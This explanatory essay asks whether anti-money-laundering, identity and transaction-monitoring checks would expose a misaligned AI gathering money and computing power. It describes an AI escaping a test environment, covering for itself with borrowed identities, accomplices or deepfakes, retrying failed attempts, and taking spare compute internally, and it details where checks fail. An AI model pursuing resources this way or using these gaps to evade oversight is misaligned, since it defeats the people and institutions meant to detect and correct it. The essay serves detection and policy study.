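# Would anti-money-laundering, identity and fraud checks expose an AI gathering resources?

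## Why gathering money and computing power might expose a misaligned AI

Banks, payment processors, cloud computing providers and many cryptocurrency firms check who their customers are and monitor what they do. Financial firms are legally required to do this under anti-money-laundering (AML) controls. According to *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), they must keep their knowledge of each customer up to date and report suspicious activity to a government body called the financial intelligence unit. A firm's know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and how risky they are. An alert is an automatic flag on an account, a payment or a pattern of use, raised before anyone has judged it. If staff at a US financial firm investigate an alert and remain suspicious, the firm files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial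 crime unit.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in markets where AI agents buy and sell, notes that identity and anti-money-laundering rules assume a human account holder. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as browsing, writing code or making payments. When an agent controls the account, it is unclear whether the customer is the person who deployed it or the company that supplied the model. An AI that nobody is directing would also have to pay for things, and rules aimed at launderers and fraudsters might expose it.

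### Resources that serve almost any goal

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The misalignment can be trivial, as in a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, an example from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). The paper also describes real laboratory cases. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

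Neither agent had any use for a bank account, but a more capable system with a longer plan might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims improve the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and money is one of the clearest examples. An AI could use money to buy computing power, which would let it run longer or run more copies of itself, and to pay people to do what software cannot. Accounts would let it receive and spend that money. Resource gathering means obtaining any of these things, and unlike designing a pathogen, it doesn't require a specialist. People with no particular training open accounts, do odd jobs online and rent servers every day.

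Thorstad grants that money is useful but argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue whatever is useful to it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because doing so would conflict with other values. The claim that an agent would pursue something to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is far stronger than the claim that it would find the thing useful or pursue it at all. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the convergence claim but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to say which of two options carries more power without knowing an agent's goals. Tarsney adds that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

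The modest version is enough here, because an AI could open an account it shouldn't have without aiming at world domination. But Thorstad's bank robbery example suggests a problem for detection. An AI with scruples, or one that is merely cautious, might earn its money through honest work, and anti-money-laundering software lets honest income pass.

### The tripwire argument

A tripwire is a check whose value lies in raising an alarm early, whether or not it blocks the act. The case for treating financial and cloud controls as tripwires for misaligned AI rests on five premises:

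1. The AI's plan needs resources that it does not already control.
2. Those resources pass through firms that check customers and monitor activity.
3. The monitoring flags what the AI does.
4. Someone understands the flag while there is still time to act on it.
5. The other stages of the plan are harder to see.

If all five premises hold, such a plan is most likely to be noticed while the AI is gathering resources. Premises 1 to 4 must all hold for anyone to notice anything. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

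There is decent evidence that ordinary monitoring obstructs AI agents. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) lists obstacles agents face when paying for things: demands for government identification, a physical address and a phone number, defences against automated sign-ups, and systems that treat agents' normal habits, such as rapid runs of payments, as suspicious. The paper presents these as problems for legitimate agents, which makes it more persuasive as evidence that such checks could expose a misaligned AI. They obstruct agents even though nobody put them there for that purpose. These obstacles may not last. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) repeats a description of agents' inability to hold money as a "huge limiting factor" and lists efforts by payment companies and crypto firms to remove it. If those efforts succeed, more honest agents will hold accounts and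 a dishonest one will stand out less.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines what outsiders could learn from open sources about an AI escaping control, supports premise 5. Some of the most telling signs are visible only to people with privileged access. These include odd allocations of computing power, unusual internal traffic, and attempts to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). A purchase from an outside firm at least exposes the AI's conduct to someone other than its developer.

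The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that whoever sees the evidence would understand it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a distinction from military intelligence between an indicator, which is something to watch for, and an indication, which is documented evidence that it is happening. They list "unauthorized resource acquisition" as one of seven indicators and expect it to show up in anomalous software calls, unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests and attempts to copy data out. These would all appear in technical logs, and the list does not include bank records. A bank could therefore hold an indication of a misaligned AI without anyone there having the indicator on a list of things to watch for.

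Even specialists can be slow to notice that an AI has escaped their control. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI apparently did not know until roughly a week later, when Hugging Face described the incident in public. The delay suggests that banks, which would have far less access to the models, could be slow too, but the incident also shows that an outside firm can bring such behavior to light. Recognizing the problem is only useful if someone then knows what to do, and Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on how to respond once an AI is operating outside human control.

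### The opposing argument

Sceptics of the checks have a case of their own, which also runs in steps:

1. The checks miss most of the crime they exist to find.
2. A failed attempt costs an AI little, so it can try again.
3. Some resources need no account at a firm that checks.

On this view the checks fail too often to matter.

The usual measure of how much the checks miss is the interdiction rate, the share of estimated criminal proceeds that authorities seize or confiscate, and the usual estimates put it very low. An AI would also lose little from a failed attempt, because much of the force of financial crime law comes from punishing the people who are caught, and a prison sentence does not deter software. The security researcher Rohlf (2024) writes in *AI Replication*, "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." If an AI loses little by failing and its attempts are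 independent of each other, enough of them will produce a success.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives cryptocurrency wallets as the example of a resource an AI could hold without a checked account. Whoever has the cryptographic keys controls the funds, and no verified identity is attached. The paper also says that agents have trouble with ordinary banking and would depend on services that accept cryptocurrency, so a seller may still have a chance to check the buyer. If an AI instead takes spare computing power inside the company that built it, there is no seller, and anti-money-laundering law does not apply. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an AI might do this simply because developers reward models for tackling assigned problems by any means they can find, and more computing power is one of those means.

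### Positions taken in 2024

Much of the early debate about self-supporting AI used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) as an AI acquiring resources, copying itself and adapting to new difficulties in the real world.

In May 2024, Segerie argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the danger was getting too little attention. In Segerie's simplified economics, if a suitable chip costs a dollar an hour to rent, an AI that can steadily earn a dollar an hour with it covers its own rent, and one that earns more can fund copies. Segerie acknowledged that GPT-4, with simple supporting software, had managed only a few of METR's dozen test tasks, and not robustly.

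Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong disagreed about which part of this would be easiest to stop. One critic thought it would be hard to prevent the crime but relatively easy to stop an AI from paying for computing power. An AI with a large budget would have to fool law enforcement and withstand general scrutiny, and it would become more visible as it did more work. Others doubted that anyone could lock down legitimate sales of computing power, because many chips are already in circulation and standards vary between sellers and countries. One participant reported having rented three high-end servers the week before without any identity check. Yet a defender of this view also expected the world to be able to shut such AIs out of most of the chip supply, and claimed only that it would be difficult to eliminate them altogether. Both sides thought larger operations would be more exposed,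 which leaves small-scale gathering as the harder problem.

Another participant knew of no law that forbade an autonomous AI from existing if it otherwise obeyed the rules, and put only about 60 per cent on humanity hunting such systems down. People might therefore understand an alarm about an AI that kept to itself and still not act on it.

Rohlf, writing that October, considered replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. An agent would first need computing power, storage and money. Honest online work might cover its running costs but probably not the training of new models. Cybercrime pays far better (Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million), but it draws the attention of police and security researchers. METR was more concerned, and in November 2024 it saw no decisive barrier to such AIs multiplying.

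These were informed judgements, not measurements, and some have held up better than others. Rohlf relied partly on the fact that no model at the time could break into well-defended systems in real time, and the Hugging Face break-in has made that part of the argument much weaker. Rohlf's economic argument is that the money has to come from somewhere and that the lucrative sources draw attention, which does not depend on how capable the models are.

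### Blocking, raising an alarm and leaving a record

A check can do three separate things, so asking only whether it works is too coarse. It can block an action, as when a firm refuses an account or declines a payment. It can alert a person who may act. It can also leave a record, such as identity documents, payment trails and usage logs, that investigators can read months later.

A control may stop an AI's activity, alert someone to it or help investigators trace it, and often does one of these without the others. An automatic check may refuse a payment without any person learning of it. A bank may file a suspicious activity report (SAR) and still let the money move. Stored logs don't block payments or alert anyone, but they may lead investigators to an AI's remaining accounts once something else has exposed it.

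To block an AI that can keep trying, financial controls would have to stop every attempt, and the sceptics are right that they don't. But detecting a single attempt could be enough to expose it. An AI that fails a hundred times has given firms a hundred chances to notice it, provided that refusals are reported to someone who can connect them. Otherwise, the AI can keep trying without adding to its risk of being caught.

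A current proposal called "know your agent" would strengthen all of these functions for AI customers. Its checks would tie an AI agent that makes payments to a responsible person and to limits on its authority. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) divides the checks into questions about who operates the agent, what it can do, what it may spend, what evidence links each action to an instruction, and who can stop it or put things right.

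### How often a check errs

An alarm's usefulness depends on its error rates, and four quantities help describe them. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad. The *false negative rate* is the share of bad cases that the check misses, and the *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are actually bad.

A hypothetical bank has a million accounts, and criminals control 100 of them, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The bank's software misses 20 per cent of the criminal accounts (false negatives) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones (false positives).

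| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All accounts | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

The software catches four criminals in five and troubles only one innocent customer in a hundred, which sounds respectable. But staff face 10,079 alerts, of which 80 are sound, so precision is 80 ÷ 10,079, or about 0.8 per cent. In general, with base rate *b*, false negative rate *n* and false positive rate *p*,

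precision = *b*(1 − *n*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*p*].

The software's precision is low mainly because criminals control so few of the accounts. If they controlled one account in a hundred, its precision would be about 45 per cent. The bank can raise the threshold for an alert so that its staff handle fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more of the criminals.

A misaligned AI would presumably be much rarer than a money launderer. If one of the 100 bad accounts belonged to such an AI and the software flagged it, premise 3 of the tripwire argument would hold. But that alert would be one of 10,079, and the reviewer who opened it would be looking for a launderer.

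## Identity checks when an account is opened

Banks use know-your-customer checks to decide whether to accept a customer, before there are any payments to monitor. An AI that wanted an account would lack most of what banks ask for: a legal name, a date of birth, a government ID and a face.

The rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of powerful states that sets the world's anti-money-laundering standards. Governments write those standards into national law, and banks apply them. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, stress that the bank is the last party in this process, so if it doesn't assess the customer, nobody else will.

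### Checking a person

A firm that opens accounts online usually starts by collecting a name, date of birth, address and identity number. Someone else could know these details, so the applicant then photographs an identity document, and software checks the image for signs of forgery. A genuine document may belong to someone else, so the applicant also takes a selfie, which software compares with the photograph on the document. Because a picture of the right face might also match, a further test, called liveness detection, looks for evidence that a living person is in front of the camera.

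The firm also checks the applicant's details against outside records and against sanctions lists, which name people and organizations it may not serve. A match with outside records is weaker evidence if the applicant has a synthetic identity, which mixes real and invented details, because the real ones will match. A match on a sanctions list may be a different person with the same name. If there is no match, the firm learns only that no authority has listed that name, and an undiscovered misaligned AI would not be on any list.

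The firm then rates the customer's risk, which should determine how much more evidence the firm demands. Findley and colleagues give the example of someone who walks into a branch with a suitcase of cash. That isn't illegal, but the bank should ask for more proof of identity, ask where the money came from and report the episode. Risk ratings are based on what similar customers have done. No bank has a history of misaligned AIs to compare an applicant with, so an AI would get the same rating as the identity it borrowed. The firm updates the file in later reviews, which may reveal that the customer's business no longer fits the description given at the start.

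Even if every step worked, the bank would know only which person had applied, not who or what operates the account afterwards. If the account holder lets software operate the account, nothing in the file becomes false, so the bank would have to notice the change from the account's activity.

### Finding the person behind a company

An AI might try to use a company to hold money, because a company is a legal person that can own property, sue and have a bank account. The rules are designed to prevent companies from hiding who is behind them. A bank should collect proof that the company exists, a copy of its by-laws and its registered address. Above all, it should identify the beneficial owner, the person who really controls the company, either in person or from a verified copy of a passport or similar document.

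Checking a passport is much easier than checking that its holder controls the company opening the account. Many companies have nominee directors, professional stand-ins who may serve hundreds of companies without knowing what those companies do or who owns them, so even a flawless check on a nominee reveals nothing about the owner. Public registers of owners don't solve this problem, because many accept declarations without proof. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found that the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

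The search for a beneficial owner is a particular obstacle to an AI because the owner has to be a human being. The AI would need an accomplice, a person it had misled or a false identity. A person may tell someone, and a false identity may fail the check or be exposed by a later investigation. A "know your agent" check would pose the same obstacle, since it also looks for a responsible person. This supports the tripwire argument, but only if banks actually look for the owner.

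Banks haven't always carried out these checks. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020), in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry*, cite a 2011 survey by Britain's financial regulator, which found that a third of the banks failed to establish who really owned corporate accounts even where the risk of money laundering was very high. Over half skipped the extra checks required for high-risk customers, and some explained that the customers were "very nice".

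### Twenty-one invented customers

A regulator's survey depends partly on what banks disclose, but researchers have also tested firms without their knowledge by writing to them as customers. In the largest early test, described in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious people and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 corporate service providers, which set up and sell companies. (Other accounts of the study give slightly different totals.) The researchers asked for shell companies, which have no real business of their own and can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Most shell companies serve lawful purposes, but one that nobody can trace to an owner is useful to criminals.

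In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe the customers they invented. Each was a consultant who wanted to limit liability, pay less tax and keep the arrangement confidential, and each emailed to ask what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. The low-risk customers came from eight small, rich countries with little perceived corruption, such as Norway and New Zealand. The corruption-risk customers came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customers were citizens of countries that the researchers associated with terrorist financing and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other emails cited the rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

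The researchers assigned the emails at random, so differences in the replies reflect the emails and not the kind of firm that received them. They counted a reply as compliant if it demanded a certified copy of a government photo ID, partly compliant if it demanded weaker identification, and non-compliant if it demanded none. The table counts all three as willingness to sell. Except in the last column, the percentages are shares of all emails sent, including unanswered ones.

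| Customer profile | Emails | Willing to sell | Certified ID required | No ID required | No ID, as share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International sample* | | | | | |
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44% | 18.9% | 8.7% | 16% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 38% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 19% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 32% | 15.3% | 5.4% | 13% |
| Offer of extra payment | 381 | 38% | 14.2% | 6.0% | 12% |
| *US sample* | | | | | |
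| Low risk | 829 | 13% | 0.4% | 11.1% | 43% |
| Corruption risk | 533 | 12% | 0.2% | 10.1% | 47% |
| Terrorism risk | 557 | 8% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 35% |

Across the whole study, providers did not ask for certified identification in 48 per cent of replies and asked for no identification at all in 22 per cent. One provider offered a customer with a terrorism-risk profile anonymous registration for an extra $25.

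Some firms avoided the riskier customers by not replying to them. In the international sample, 58 per cent of the terrorism-risk emails went unanswered, against 45 per cent of the low-risk ones. But the firms that did reply asked for much the same documents whatever the risk. They demanded certified documents in about 34 per cent of replies to low-risk customers, compared with 33 per cent for corruption risk and 37 per cent for terrorism risk.

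Citing the international rules made no significant difference to compliance. When the customer offered extra money, demands for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent of emails. Findley and colleagues say they fell "precipitously", which is a strong word for a drop of that size. The share of firms asking for nothing also fell, so the offer seems to have led some firms to ask for weaker documents rather than for none.

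The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without asking for identification. It came to 12 for the international sample, where 8.4 per cent of all emails produced such an offer. If each approach had an independent 8.4 per cent chance of success, a customer would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.916¹²) of at least one offer after 12 approaches, and about a 93 per cent chance after 30. The sceptics' argument that repeated attempts will eventually succeed therefore looks right for shell companies.

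Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than providers in rich countries, contrary to what most people expected. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the conduct of 1,639 firms in 176 countries with the official grades that FATF assessors had given those countries. On two of the three relevant standards, the grades predicted almost nothing about what firms did, and on the third they explained less than 4 per cent of the variation. A country's strict laws are therefore poor evidence that an AI, or anyone else, would face a strict check there.

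The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020–21 and found no improvement, although governments around the world had introduced stricter ownership rules in the decade between the two rounds. Non-compliant offers rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches, but the rounds covered different pools of firms, and Findley and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so small a change.

### Asking banks for an account

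An untraceable company is of limited use without a bank account, and banks face much closer supervision than company sellers. In their second experiment, summarized in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real companies and asked banks to open accounts for them. They approached about 5,000 banks, three times each, and about 7,000 intermediaries that help customers get accounts.

This time the emails contained no false information, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. A company's country of registration signalled its risk. Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk baseline. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested tax evasion, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, and Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. Some emails added that the owner would not disclose his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance. The researchers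 also set the company's stated turnover at $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, to see whether banks would take more care, or more risks, with a bigger customer.

The banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 approaches, a response rate of 22.7 per cent. The missing replies are weak evidence of caution, because about 75 per cent of banks had also ignored an earlier, harmless enquiry. The researchers tried phoning 95 of those banks and could not reach most of them. Many of the banks that didn't reply probably don't deal with foreign strangers by email.

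The rate at which firms broke the rules depends heavily on whether firms that did not reply are counted. Findley and colleagues combine the requests for accounts made through intermediaries with the second round of requests for shell companies. Of 18,710 approaches, 821 produced an offer that did not require the owner's identification, which is 4.4 per cent of all approaches or about 15 per cent of replies. A table in the same paper gives non-compliance as 7.3 per cent of approaches, which would be about 23 per cent of replies, and Findley and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures. Neither figure is for banks alone, and banks may have done better than the intermediaries.

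Banks reacted to the most alarming customers mainly by refusing them or not replying. They refused the Pakistani entities and the customers who demanded secrecy more often, but the banks that kept corresponding did not ask for more evidence. Banks asked companies from the offshore havens for proper identification slightly less often than they asked the baseline companies, when they should have asked more often. Turnover made no significant difference. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to react much more strongly to risk.

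The 2021 working paper calls banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The abstract in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's replication data for the published article calls them "moderately responsive", with small effects. This milder wording fits the refusals better. Either way, Findley and colleagues suggest that staff follow a standard script instead of weighing each case. It is easy to script a request for every applicant's passport, but not the work of finding out whether the passport belongs to the real owner. About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's.

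Given this pattern, an AI's application might fail if it looked like a textbook risk. A bland application would get the standard treatment, and nobody would look into it more closely just because it was bland.

### What an emailed offer leaves out

A bank that agrees by email to open an account might still not open it. The employee who answers enquiries may not be the one who approves customers, and a compliance officer might later demand documents that the first reply didn't mention. If so, the audits overstate how easily an anonymous customer can open an account. They could also understate it, because a firm that asks for a certified passport may accept a poor forgery. The fictitious consultants had no documents to send, so their correspondence couldn't test whether firms would accept forgeries.

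The emails also came from companies, mostly writing from abroad. Someone opening a personal account through a phone app would face a different check, and the audits don't give a failure rate for it.

The audits are good evidence about whether firms block suspicious customers, but very thin evidence about whether they raise an alarm, which is a larger gap for the tripwire argument. The researchers could see whether a firm replied, but not whether anyone there raised an internal alert or filed a suspicious activity report. A few company sellers threatened to go to the police. Others may have reported the approach without saying so, including some that never replied.

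In a separate study, Findley and colleagues planned to open accounts with some of the banks that replied, wire money between them, and send someone with a background in white-collar law enforcement to make enquiries in person in seven financial centres. An earlier, much smaller audit did get as far as opening accounts. *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* describes Sharman's attempts to found companies without proof of identity and then open bank accounts for them. According to Business News Australia's *International banking laws exposed*, Sharman contacted 45 providers in 22 countries, spent $10,000, and obtained both companies and accounts. This shows that such attempts could succeed at the time, but 45 providers are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the test is now well over a decade old.

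### How often remote checks make mistakes

The audits measured whether firms asked for identification, while the US Department of Homeland Security has tested how well software judges the identification that customers submit. In its Remote Identity Validation Rally, the department evaluated commercial systems at a test facility, separately for document inspection, face matching and liveness detection. It set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

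Only one of the seven document inspection systems tested met the thresholds on every measure, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The testers gave the systems genuine documents from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones from a government laboratory. Five systems accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet the threshold, and four rejected too many genuine ones. One rejected more than 97 per cent of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10 per cent of the fraudulent ones. The system that met every threshold appears to be made by Microblink, which reports in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* that its system accepted 0.88 per cent of fraudulent documents and rejected 3.15 per cent of genuine ones.

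In an earlier round, the department withheld the detailed error rates for documents so as not to help fraudsters, but Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that an official described them as "quite large". Performance varied with the issuing state and the phone used to photograph the document. The department recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10 per cent, and Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* notes that this advice is now part of the digital identity guidelines of NIST, the US standards institute. This is a modest standard, since a system that only just met it would let through one forgery in ten.

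Software is much better at comparing faces. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten of the systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But the typical system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document, and only seven systems kept that error rate acceptable. Tests that pair people at random therefore make face matching look safer than it would be against a fraudster who had some choice of whose document to use.

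Results for liveness detection fell in between. The department tested six active systems, which require the user to do something, and twelve passive ones, which do not. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the active systems stopped enough fake faces to meet the threshold, but only one of the passive systems did. That one accepted 1.7 per cent of the fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of real users.

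These error rates apply to the fakes that the testers used. Better deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses of real or invented people) could raise the rates even if the checking software stayed the same. An AI that can produce convincing images and video would benefit from such improvements, so 2025 test results are a weak guide to how these checks would perform against it.

Still, an impostor who needs a forged document and a fake face has to get past two checks. Suppose a firm used the best document checker and an active liveness test that accepted 3.3 per cent of fakes, as one tested product did. If the two checks' errors were independent, about 3 in 10,000 attempts would pass both. Real errors are probably not independent, and most firms won't have bought the best products, but figures like these count against the claim that identity checks don't work. The checks are weaker against a genuine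 person with a genuine document who applies on someone else's behalf, because none of them is designed to detect that.

### The cost to honest customers

Stricter checks usually catch more impostors but also turn away more honest people. One active liveness system in the Maryland tests stopped every fake face but rejected about 6 per cent of real users, more than the department's threshold allowed. Honest people who lack the right documents or a good enough phone are especially likely to be turned away.

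Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them submit forgeries. The most lenient system in the tests rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of fraudulent ones. At those rates, it would reject about 600 genuine applicants and accept about 14 forgeries. Microblink's system was stricter and more accurate against forgeries.

| | Forgeries accepted | Honest applicants rejected |
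|---|---|---|
| Lenient system | 14 | 599 |
| Stricter system | 1 | 3,147 |

The stricter system stops 13 more forgeries but turns away about 2,550 more honest applicants, or nearly 200 for each extra forgery stopped. The two systems are different products. A single product at two settings would give different figures, but the firm would face the same kind of choice. Banks that lose customers with every false rejection have a reason to stay lenient.

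Making the check stricter also helps less with exposing an AI than with blocking it. The stricter system rejects 3,246 applications, of which only 99 are forgeries, so an AI's failed attempt would be hard to distinguish from thousands of rejected applications by honest people with genuine documents and poor photographs.

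## How banks monitor transactions and report suspicion

Once an account is open, the bank has to judge the customer mainly by the account's activity. If an AI operates an account in a real person's name, monitoring that activity is the bank's main remaining chance to notice the AI.

### From a payment to a report

Suppose a freelance designer opens an account and tells the bank to expect about $3,000 a month from a few clients. An AI later takes control of the account. In one month, the account receives $14,000 from 40 strangers, and the AI pays most of the money to a company that rents out computing power.

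A bank can recognise unusual activity by comparing it with the customer's profile. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, states that a bank must understand the purpose of each customer relationship well enough to build a risk profile, then monitor the account for suspicious transactions. Monitoring software sorts payments by type, such as wire, cheque or card purchase, and runs tests called scenarios on the types it covers. One scenario might compare a month's income with the profile and raise an alert if the difference exceeds a set threshold.

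An analyst opens the alert, reads the customer's file and looks for an ordinary explanation. Perhaps the designer has started selling templates online. The analyst either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who examines the account more thoroughly and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

Employees can also start an investigation without an alert. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, describes a 2021 case in which an employee reported unusual transactions that no automated alert had flagged. An analyst then linked them to possible human trafficking. Employees would have fewer chances to notice unusual activity by an AI that never visits a branch.

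The bank must report transactions that total at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that one of the following is true:

- the money comes from crime, or the transaction disguises money that does;
- someone designed the transaction to evade reporting rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

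The last ground is the most useful against a misaligned AI because the bank doesn't have to identify a crime. The designer's account could qualify even if all 40 strangers received honest work. But this ground doesn't apply if the bank has a reasonable explanation, and an AI that writes fluent emails could probably supply one. The duty to report also covers attempted transactions, so a refused payment can still lead to a report. This supports the tripwire argument, which depends on someone hearing about failed attempts.

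A bank generally has 30 calendar days after first detecting suspicious facts to file a report, and the regulation allows another 30 if it has not identified a suspect. A bank that takes a year to notice a suspicious payment can therefore still file on time.

After filing a report, a bank decides separately whether to restrict or close the account. TD Bank was slow to close accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, accounts that its staff had asked to close received more than $5 billion while awaiting closure, an average of more than $250,000 each. In October 2018, its investigators asked to close the accounts of a brokerage with over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity. The bank filed reports on the brokerage but let it keep trading until July 2019.

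### Cash reports and suspicious activity reports

US banks also file currency transaction reports, which require no suspicion. A bank must report any cash transaction over $10,000 within 15 days and must add up smaller cash transactions by the same customer on the same day.

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, about 335,000 registered financial institutions and other filers send in reports, which in fiscal 2025 included 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million SARs, or about 13,000 SARs a day. The number of SARs has risen by about 12 per cent from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022.

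Cash reports are unlikely to expose an AI directly, because it would need a person to carry banknotes to a branch. The bank must record the name and address of whoever presents the cash, so a report could lead investigators to an accomplice. But banks don't always record these details correctly. FinCEN found that TD Bank failed to name one man in more than 500 cash reports covering over $400 million. Prosecutors later charged him over an unlicensed money-transfer business.

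### Four ways to flag an account

The simplest way to flag an account is a *rule*, which raises an alert when a quantity, such as the amount the account receives in a month, exceeds a fixed limit. If the limit were $12,000, the designer's $14,000 would trigger an alert, but so would a surgeon's ordinary monthly salary of $20,000. Staff can easily explain a rule to a regulator, but it treats very different customers alike.

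A *distance-from-normal score* allows for those differences. If μ is the account's usual monthly income and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much that income normally varies, the score is

*z* = (*x* − μ) ÷ σ.

If the designer usually receives $3,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, the month with $14,000 scores 11. A surgeon who usually receives $20,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000 scores 0.25 in a month with $20,500. The software can combine several independent scores as √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + …). Three measurements that are each two standard deviations from normal give a combined distance of about 3.5, so an account can be very unusual overall even if each measurement is only mildly unusual.

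This method needs no examples of past crimes, which helps when looking for something no bank has seen before, but it does need a sensible idea of what is normal. A new account has no history, so the bank has to compare it with similar customers. If an AI had run the designer's account from the first day, its conduct would become the account's history, and only later changes would look unusual. Many unusual events are innocent, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house.

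A *supervised classifier* learns from past cases that people have labelled as suspicious or innocent. A common version, logistic regression, adds up weighted features of the account and converts the total into a probability:

*s* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

Suppose a trained classifier starts at −7, adds 2 if the account is new and adds 3 if money leaves on the day it arrives. An account with neither feature gets a probability of about 0.1 per cent, and an account with both gets about 12 per cent. The labels largely come from analysts' earlier decisions, so the classifier learns to find the kinds of case analysts already recognize. It would catch a misaligned AI only if the AI behaved like the launderers and fraudsters in the training data.

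A *network method* also looks at whom an account is connected to. It treats accounts as points and joins them with lines if they pay each other or share something, such as a phone number or a device. In one simple version, the software blends an account's own score *s* with the average score *n* of its neighbours:

*r* = (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* × *n*.

Suppose an account scores 0.1 by itself, its neighbours average 0.9 and *a* is 0.5. Its blended score is 0.5, which may be enough to trigger an alert when its own score would not. An AI running 50 small accounts might keep each one unremarkable, but the links between them could still expose it. A shared device is much stronger evidence of a connection than payments to the same large computing company, because very few strangers share a device while millions of innocent customers pay those companies.

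Each bank sees only its own part of the network. US law allows registered institutions to share information about suspected laundering with each other, and FinCEN counted more than 7,200 registered institutions in fiscal 2025. But only about 65,000 SARs, or 1.4 per cent of the total, mentioned such sharing.

### Tests on invented payments

The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, has tested how much banks could gain by sharing data more widely. Its Project Aurora (2023) created simulated people, firms and payments, and included money laundering schemes among them. The researchers compared banks working separately with banks pooling their data, both within a country and across borders. Network analysis of the pooled data found up to three times as many schemes as the usual rules applied bank by bank, with up to 80 per cent fewer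 false positives.

Project Hertha (2025), which the BIS ran with the Bank of England, tested a less ambitious arrangement, in which the operator of a payment system helps banks find illicit accounts. The operator sees payments between many banks but knows little about the customers. In a simulation of 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, banks found 12 per cent more of the illicit accounts when they added the operator's analysis to their own, so a bank that had found 50 would now find 56. The improvement was 26 per cent for patterns of crime that were new to the systems.

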